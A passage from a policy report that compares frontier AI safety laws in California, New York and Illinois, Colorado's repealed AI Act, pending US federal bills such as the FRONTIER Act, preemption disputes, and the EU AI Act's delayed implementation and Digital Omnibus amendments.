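| Main duties | Safety protocol, full shutdown, customer checks by computing clusters | Published framework, model reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | As SB 53, without whistleblower protection | As SB 53, plus yearly independent audits |
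| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025, amended 2026 | Signed July 2026 |
| Start | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 |

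The Illinois column follows Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final bill. CSIS gives the Illinois deadline for reporting incidents as 15 days. California, New York and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The three enacted laws, all from large states, define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

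It is hard to say how many models these laws cover. CSIS cites Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computing power used to train AI models. In May 2026, Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations, one from OpenAI and two from Elon Musk's xAI. It listed none from Anthropic, although the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the White House the month before. The count is more likely low because developers disclose little than because few models exceed the threshold. A regulator that relies on public information to decide which developers are covered would have the same problem.

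The Illinois audits address a weakness of SB 53, under which the public must trust a company's claim that it follows its own framework. From 2028, an independent auditor will check this every year, subject to rules on competence and conflicts of interest, and the company must publish a report of the result. However, the auditor tests the company against its own commitments, so a vague framework is easier to pass than a strict one. Illinois limits this problem by requiring frameworks to address ten topics, including risk thresholds and the security of model weights, but it does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk.

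CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed and that the modest ones, which resemble what leading companies already do, became law. This weakens the case that these laws change behaviour. However, California can now fine a company for breaking its published framework, whereas there was no penalty for dropping a voluntary commitment. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

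Only SB 53 is in force so far. It took effect on January 1, 2026, as UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* notes. In 2027, California's emergency office and attorney general must start publishing yearly summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports, which will be the first official evidence of how the law is working. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so they may not show which companies comply.

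Illinois is slower. It will have taken about 23 months to go from a bill to its first duties, and almost three years to reach frameworks and audits. Other states have done less. Connecticut adopted only protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts had not passed by mid-2026.

### Colorado's three laws and no duty in force

Colorado tried to regulate a different risk, discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, housing and medical care. Its AI Act, signed in May 2024, would have given companies that built or used such systems a duty of care and required them to run risk management programmes and assess the effects of their systems.

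None of this took effect. In 2025 Colorado's legislators tried to narrow the act, failed to agree, and postponed its effective date to June 30, 2026. Opponents then challenged it in federal court, the Justice Department joined them, and a court order paused enforcement. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 189. According to Engine, it repeals the act and replaces it with notice and disclosure rules that start in January 2027. A tracker could count three Colorado AI laws in three years (the original, the delay and the replacement), although the state has yet to enforce any duty under them.

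Babwah Brennen and his colleagues found that all of the dozens of broad bills against AI discrimination in other states in 2025 failed. Virginia's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it. Texas passed a broad AI law that year, after legislators removed most of the duties it would have placed on private companies. New York's Senate passed a Colorado-style bill in 2026 and sent it to the lower house in June.

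The frontier laws probably fared better because their main duties fall on a handful of very rich companies, most of which already publish safety frameworks. Colorado's act would have applied to ordinary employers, landlords and insurers that use AI, many of which would have had to set up compliance programmes from scratch.

### Did federal pressure change what states do?

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with onerous ones. Babwah Brennen suggests this may have led fewer states to legislate and steered the rest towards safer topics. By July 1, 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. The number of laws fell by a smaller proportion, from 121 to 109.

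Much of the drop is due to legislative calendars. Texas, North Dakota, Nevada and Montana hold no regular sessions in even-numbered years. If all four were among the 39, then 29 states should be compared with 35, a fall of 17 percent instead of 26. Texas passed 12 AI-related laws in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count, which equals the difference between 121 and 109. Some states, including Oregon and North Carolina, have shorter sessions in election years. Ten of the states without a new AI law were also still in session on July 1.

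However, NYU counted 109 AI laws enacted by states in the first half of 2026, more than the 99 that MultiState counted for all of 2024, the last year with the same legislative calendar.

If the order had deterred states from passing AI laws, the effect should have been strongest in Republican states and states with a lot of broadband money at stake. By July, 61 percent of the states where Republicans control both the legislature and the governorship had passed an AI law, compared with 69 percent of those where Democrats control both. The gap is small, and many other things could explain it.

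The broadband figures give no sign that the threat worked. States without a new AI law had more money at stake, an average of $921 million compared with $742 million for states with one. California has since moved to the second group, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), and the averages are now $874 million and $780 million. (Babwah Brennen's article prints these two averages the other way round, but only this order fits his earlier figures.) Texas, which had the largest allocation of any state at about $3.3 billion, is in the first group only because its legislature did not meet. Without Texas, the first group's average drops to about $745 million, below the second group's.

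The topics of state law did change. Legislators passed 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, after two in 2025, and several states began to restrict data centres, which they used to attract with tax breaks. Trump's order had exempted both child safety and data centre infrastructure, but Babwah Brennen thinks both topics would have drawn attention anyway. Before the order, he and his colleagues had predicted more laws on AI and child safety, and California and New York had already passed chatbot laws that other states could copy.

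Colorado is the clearest case of direct federal influence, because the Justice Department joined the suit against its act shortly before legislators replaced it. Even there, legislators had already tried to weaken the act the year before. As of mid-June 2026, the Associated Press had seen no sign that the White House had carried out its threats to sue states under the order or withhold money from them. Babwah Brennen and his colleagues think the 2025 attempt in Congress to freeze state AI laws instead encouraged several Democratic states to legislate, including New York with its RAISE Act.

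### The objection to fifty sets of rules

Companies complain more about the differences between state laws than about any one law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, warned in December 2026 that each state has its own definitions, duties and methods of enforcement. It argues that these differences raise costs and create legal uncertainty, and that a single national approach would be better. Engine adds that a startup with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations without the legal staff of a large company.

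The complaint is well founded for chatbots. The new laws share core requirements, such as a warning that the chatbot is not human, but they differ on age checks and parental controls. Oregon lets individuals sue, and Georgia's law also applies to chatbots inside other products. A small company can easily be subject to all of these laws.

It is much weaker for frontier models. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions and thresholds, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the result as essentially a national framework. A company that meets the Illinois rules has done most of the work needed to comply in the other two states, but still has to deal with separate agencies and some different deadlines. Startups with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from the main duties. Engine replies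 that the rules still affect startups that build on large models, but gives no example.

CSIS defends this variety, arguing that states are test beds for national law. California tested the idea of a shutdown duty, which nobody has since revived. Proposals to require outside audits failed in California and New York before Illinois adopted one, and Congress will be able to see how the audits work before it decides whether to require them nationally. This argument depends on states continuing to try different things, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they have already agreed on one template.

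Each of the three states also lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent to its own. Illinois accepts such a standard only if it requires independent audits at least as rigorous as those in SB 315.

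## The US Congress: many bills, few laws

Members of Congress introduced 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, according to the 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which searched bills for the phrase "artificial intelligence". Nine became law in 2022 and only one in 2023, so the enactment rate fell from about 10 percent to less than 1 percent. The 2025 edition found that proposals increased again in 2024 but few passed. The 2026 edition counts only enacted laws.

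Two-year sessions and companion bills distort these figures, as they do in the states. The 2023 bills still had another year to pass. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a ban on deceptive AI-generated election material twice, as H.R. 5272 in the House and S. 1213 in the Senate.

### More hearings, and more witnesses from industry

Congressional attention grew much faster than the number of laws. Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at AI-related hearings in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The share of witnesses from companies rose from 13 percent in the Congress of 2017–2018 to 37 percent in the one that began in 2025, while the share from government fell from 35 to 10 percent and the share from universities from 26 to 15 percent. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, although "other", which includes nonprofits, is slightly higher in its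 chart, at 38 percent.

That makes about 38 industry witnesses in 2025. Legislators now hear from fewer academics and officials per company representative than in 2017. They have good reason to question the companies that build the strongest models, and a witness count can't show whether legislators believed the answers.

Between 2017 and 2025, more witnesses testified to Congress on general AI governance (113) than on any other subject, followed by national security and defence (74). Despite this attention, Congress had not enacted a frontier safety law as of early December 2026.

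### The Take It Down Act

The best-known AI law Congress has passed is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2.

Senators introduced the bill in June 2024 and had to reintroduce it in January 2025 because a new Congress had begun. Platforms had a year after the signing to set up a removal process, so the 48-hour duty started in May 2026. That was 23 months after the bill's introduction and 16 months after its reintroduction, so counting the reintroduction as a new proposal makes Congress look faster than it was.

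The act was probably easier to pass because it bans a single misuse with obvious victims and puts no duty on the companies that build AI models. It does not appear to let victims sue for damages, although Stanford HAI writes that it does. A separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would give victims of sexually explicit fakes that right. Steptoe's tracker shows that the bill passed the Senate in January 2026 and had gone no further by June.

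### Attempts to stop state laws

Much of the argument in Congress has been about *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. It would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal safety rules. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. That vote does not appear in any count of enacted laws, but it left the states free to pass the frontier safety laws that followed.

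The White House then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump's order of December 2025 set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, tied some federal funding to states' cooperation, and asked officials to draft a national standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.

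By mid-June 2026, the Associated Press had found no lawsuits or funding cuts resulting from the order, apart from the Justice Department's part in the suit against Colorado's AI Act.

The debate changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong cyber abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to preempt state safety laws. At the start of June, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

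OpenAI published its own plan the same week. It proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, the plan accepted federal duties in return for preemption.

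### The Great American AI Act

One bill in the previous US Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power, but it never left committee.

On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Its main duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. These developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

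Each of these developers would have to hire an *independent verification organization*, an auditor with a federal licence. The auditor would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. In Illinois, auditors test a company only against its own commitments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would issue the licences. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.

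Companies could be fined up to $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to order companies to comply. The summary doesn't mention any power for an agency to halt a dangerous model without a court order.

In return, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on the use of AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking. The three states' frontier safety laws would have been "federalized", and state attorneys general would have helped enforce the federal version. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but harmful on balance because of its preemption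 clause.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to committee on July 23 and lists it as pending there.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill describes three tiers of developer:

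- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A *large* developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit.
- A *very large* developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also let a licensed verification organization assess it continuously.

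The spending test would cover companies that a revenue test misses. A startup with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending is exempt from the main duties in California's SB 53 and the June draft, but would be a large developer under the July bill if it trained a model above the computing threshold. Registration would also help the government find out whom the law covers, which is hard to do from public information. However, according to the summary, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to change the law if smaller models turned out to be dangerous.

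A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could not pass its audit by promising little. The verifiers would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This test goes further than the state laws, which set no acceptable level of risk, but it is loose. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could use the test to justify a considerable risk to people who never agreed to bear it.

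The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million for breaking the bill's other rules.

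*Congress moves at tech pace*, a comparison of the June draft and the July bill, notes that the bill shortened the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers. The bill also dropped much of the funding. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the new Under Secretary would have no authorised budget or special hiring powers, and only 180 days to write the main rules. The June draft would have given the budget and the hiring powers to CAISI, which already exists. A regulator without staff could miss its deadlines, and the new duties would then be late or badly designed.

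The preemption clause became narrower. It would stop states from imposing duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models, outside audits, and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. It mentions no expiry date, whereas the June draft's clause would have lapsed after three years.

This changed Bullock's verdict. In a press release collected by Capitol Releases, he called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he said it still had flaws. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers.

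### The November proposals

On November 19, 2026, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. It would also provide for outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

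| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July bill | SAFE AI Act, November announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Frontier developers |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Outside review |
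| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | Required |
| Power to force changes | Court injunctions | Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary | Emergency authority |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Civil penalties |
| Effect on state law | Preempts laws on AI development for three years | Preempts frontier rules on transparency, audits and incidents | States may go further |

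By December 4, the SAFE AI Act had become a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare both with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which they consider the least prescriptive of the three. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws. Trahan's revision had dropped its preemption clause, which caused most of the opposition in June and July.

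Most of these bills use the size of a model or company to decide what they cover. A July bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) instead defines a frontier model by its ability, as it is or after modification, to perform tasks that seriously threaten national security or public health and safety. This would cover a dangerous model even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it.

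### One national rule or many

Congressman Jay Obernolte's office defends preemption as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's office argued in June that the federal government can run audits and disclosure rules better than states. A federal agency can also draw on classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks, and can halt a model nationwide. These are good reasons to have a federal law, but they do not show that Congress must also forbid stricter state laws.

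Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. If Congress preempts state law and then fails to update its own, nobody can respond to a new risk. Congress's record partly supports this worry, since it has passed about 25 AI-related laws in a decade and none on frontier safety. Carson's group says in its principles for a federal framework that it would accept preemption if it were narrow and conditional.

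The July bill would also help companies less than it first appears. It would override state frontier safety laws, which barely differ, but keep state laws that protect minors and laws on how people use AI. A small chatbot company would therefore still face most of the differences in state law that it complains about.

The dispute crosses party lines. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that many in the industry and the Trump administration favoured preemption, while activists on both left and right opposed it. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter".

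### Rules without a statute

The administration's policy on frontier models has changed faster than anything in Congress. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025 and introduced voluntary reviews in June 2026. By early December, Hashim and colleagues write, the administration's approach had become so restrictive that Schiff's licensing plan would in effect write it into law. By their account, developers already needed something close to government approval before a release, although Congress had passed no law requiring it.

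A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. That deadline is a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins, and Congress is still debating who should license auditors.

Legislative trackers do not record any of this because there is no bill to count. The June order should add one entry to Stanford HAI's tally of federal regulations, whether agencies review every new model or none. A decision to hold back one model, or a deadline that officials give directly to companies, may never appear in the Federal Register. A count of enacted laws would therefore show almost no federal action affecting frontier developers in 2026.

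A president can drop such rules quickly, as Trump did with Biden's order. A statute would last longer, but it could also limit what the government can already do. The July FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In a simple count, that bill would be new regulation, even though this clause could remove some of the administration's existing leverage.

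### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Hearings were the only part of the federal response already growing quickly. The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before the election, but noted that it would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which Democrats cannot reach without Republican votes.

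It is unclear what Trump would sign. His administration has wanted preemption since 2025, and none of the three leading bills now blocks stronger state laws. Restoring preemption might win his approval but lose the votes of members who opposed it in June. However, the administration already restricts releases in practice, so it would struggle to argue that a federal check on new models is unworkable.

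Frontier developers are also trying to shape the law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

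Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed more demanding rules in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The July FRONTIER Act already covered part of this, since its emergency orders could stop a model's development as well as its release. Its summary contains no waiting period. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules that would favour it.

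Every bill that has not passed will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If sponsors reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and Congress passes it by the end of March, which would be unusually fast, the Act's 180-day deadline for the main rules would fall in late September.

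## The EU AI Act: from enactment to enforcement

The European Union has moved past the proposal stage, where Congress is stuck. It adopted the AI Act in June 2024, a little over three years after its executive arm, the European Commission, proposed it. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but most of its duties were due to start later, and enforcement depended on regulators and technical standards that did not yet exist. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's most detailed rules, those for high-risk systems, days before many of them were due to apply.

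### What the Act covers

As an EU regulation, the Act binds companies in all 27 member states directly, without national laws to put it into effect. It does four main things:

- It bans some uses of AI, including social scoring and manipulative systems. Fines for these can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act enforcement begins, reshaping startup compliance landscape*.
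- It sets requirements for *high-risk* systems, which cover problems such as bias, poor accuracy and weak security. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, credit or policing. Others are safety components of products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices.
- It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to mark AI-generated content.
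- It puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced ones.

Most AI systems fall into none of these groups and face no new duties, as the European Commission points out. National authorities supervise most of the systems that fall into one. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

### From proposal to duty

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the official text of the Act, spread the start dates over two and a half years. The table compares these dates with the current ones and shows the number of years since the Commission's proposal of April 2021.

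| Part of the Act | Original start | Current start | Years from proposal to current start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged | 3.8 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged | 4.3 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged | 5.3 |
| Transparency about chatbots and AI content | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged, but older systems had until December 2, 2026 to mark their content | 5.3 |
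| High-risk systems, by use | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 6.6 |
| High-risk systems, in products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 7.3 |

The Act's first mandate took effect in February 2025, 3.8 years after the proposal, but that figure makes the Act look faster than it is. The mandate, which started alongside the bans, was a duty to make sure that staff know enough about AI. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants will not have to meet the high-risk rules until almost three years after that. Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030, more than nine years after the proposal.

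The EU took about 38 months to get from proposing the AI Act to adopting it, and the rules on hiring software start about 42 months after adoption, so negotiation explains only about half of the delay.

The figure for general-purpose models, by contrast, overstates the delay, because negotiators added those rules after the 2021 proposal. Developers had binding duties about 2.7 years after the end of 2022, when generative AI took off, and the Commission could enforce them after about 3.7 years.

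### Most countries missed the deadline for naming regulators

Each member state had until August 2, 2025, to name at least one *market surveillance authority*, which investigates AI systems on the market, and one *notifying authority*, which approves the bodies that check high-risk systems before sale. Most were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of their choices.

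Six weeks after the deadline, Newswav's *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*, a repost of a Euronews story, listed only seven countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain.

Little changed over the winter. The European Commission keeps a list of *single points of contact*, the authorities that represent each country in dealings with the public and the rest of the EU. In March 2026 the list covered 8 of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), the same seven plus Italy. Three of the eight entries on the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page carry a note that the national decision is still pending.

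According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, 9 member states had named both types of authority as of June 17, 2026, 6 had named neither, and the other 12 had named one or announced plans. More than ten months after the deadline, a third of the member states had therefore met the requirement. Denmark still had no national supervisor in August, according to *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a story in the Danish newspaper B.T.

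The Act's bans have applied across the EU since February 2025, but they rely on national authorities to take complaints and investigate. In a country with no such authority, a banned system is still illegal, but nobody is responsible under the Act for stopping it.

Member states did better at naming the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act. All 27 have done so, mostly by listing existing agencies. A market surveillance authority for AI, by contrast, needs new powers, and often a new law, money and technical staff.

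The Commission can open legal proceedings against a country that has named no authority, as it has done under the Data Governance Act, an EU law on data sharing. Agence Europe reported that 18 countries received formal letters for failing to name an authority under that law. Such delays are therefore common in the EU and are weak evidence of how governments see AI in particular.

### The standards are more than a year late

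The high-risk rules are written in general terms, so in 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards that spell out how to comply. A company that follows an approved standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning regulators treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but must then show that their methods are good enough.

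The standards were due in August 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that by April of that year the standards bodies expected to finish in 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional package of measures" that the bodies adopted in October 2025, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The measures aim to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, which would still be 14 to 16 months late.

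After a standard is published, the Commission reviews it against the Act before it can list it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The presumption of conformity starts only with that listing. Even on the new schedule, no company could have relied on these standards on August 2, 2026, when the first high-risk rules were due to start.

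The standards writer Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, a tight timetable and the standards bodies' limited resources. The committee, one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation, also has to reach consensus. It could not simply copy existing international work, because some of the Act's requirements have no counterpart there.

The Commission was also late with its guidance on high-risk systems. It missed the February 2, 2026, deadline, the second it had missed for this guidance, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches*, which cites the news site Euractiv. With detailed duties months away, companies therefore had no standards or official guidance, and in many countries they did not know who would supervise them.

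### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The high-risk duties would start when standards and other support became available, but no later than a set date. The European Parliament wanted fixed dates instead, for "predictability and legal certainty". It adopted that position by 569 votes to 45 in March 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

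Fixed dates were the better choice. With a movable date, a slow standards committee could have delayed the law, and companies would not have known when to be ready.

Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal on May 7 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), entered into force on July 27, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. Postponing part of the AI Act took the EU about eight months, compared with 38 months to adopt it.

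The rules for high-risk uses were postponed by 16 months and those for products by 12. The practical delay is longer for some systems, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the rules start. Under the Omnibus, a company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the start date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The postponement therefore gives companies more time to bring exempt systems to market. Software that changes often will lose the exemption sooner than a machine whose design stays the same for ten years.

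Other changes loosened the Act. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The Omnibus shortened the registration form for systems that are used in a high-risk field but that a company judges not to be high-risk. It also took machinery out of the main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028.

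The Omnibus also makes parts of the law stricter. It bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers apps made for this purpose, as well as other systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. It began to apply on December 2, 2026, about eight months after Parliament voted for a ban on "nudifier" apps. Like the US Take It Down Act, it targets a single misuse and became law quickly.

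The AI Office now also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it gained the power to inspect a company's offices in the EU and order the company to preserve documents. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses.

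The Omnibus's provisions have to be classified separately as tightening or loosening regulation, because some delay or soften the rules for high-risk AI systems while others add bans and strengthen central enforcement.

### Rules for general-purpose models

The Omnibus did not change when the rules for general-purpose models take effect. Since August 2025, developers have had to document certain information about these models, though some open-source models are exempt. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations,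 a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

A voluntary *code of practice* describes how developers can meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI signed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

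The legal duties apply whether or not a company signs the code of practice. Meta didn't sign, so it must find its own way to show that it meets the same duties as Google, which did. Signing doesn't prove compliance, because the Omnibus notes that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. It still indicates which commitments a company accepts. xAI accepted the chapter on severe risks and rejected the rest.

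For the first year, the Commission could not enforce any of this. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists. The panel has 60 experts and can warn the AI Office about systemic risks, but it cannot order a company to do anything. The limits of this arrangement became clear in 2026, when the EU spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. Anthropic agreed in June, according to The Next Web, a technology news site.

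Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and restrict a model's access to the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for California's main duties, the maximum fine is €15 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

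The detailed procedure for evaluations and fines took effect on August 10, eight days after the powers themselves, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The procedure covers how developers must give access to a model, how the Commission picks outside experts and how a company can respond to preliminary findings.

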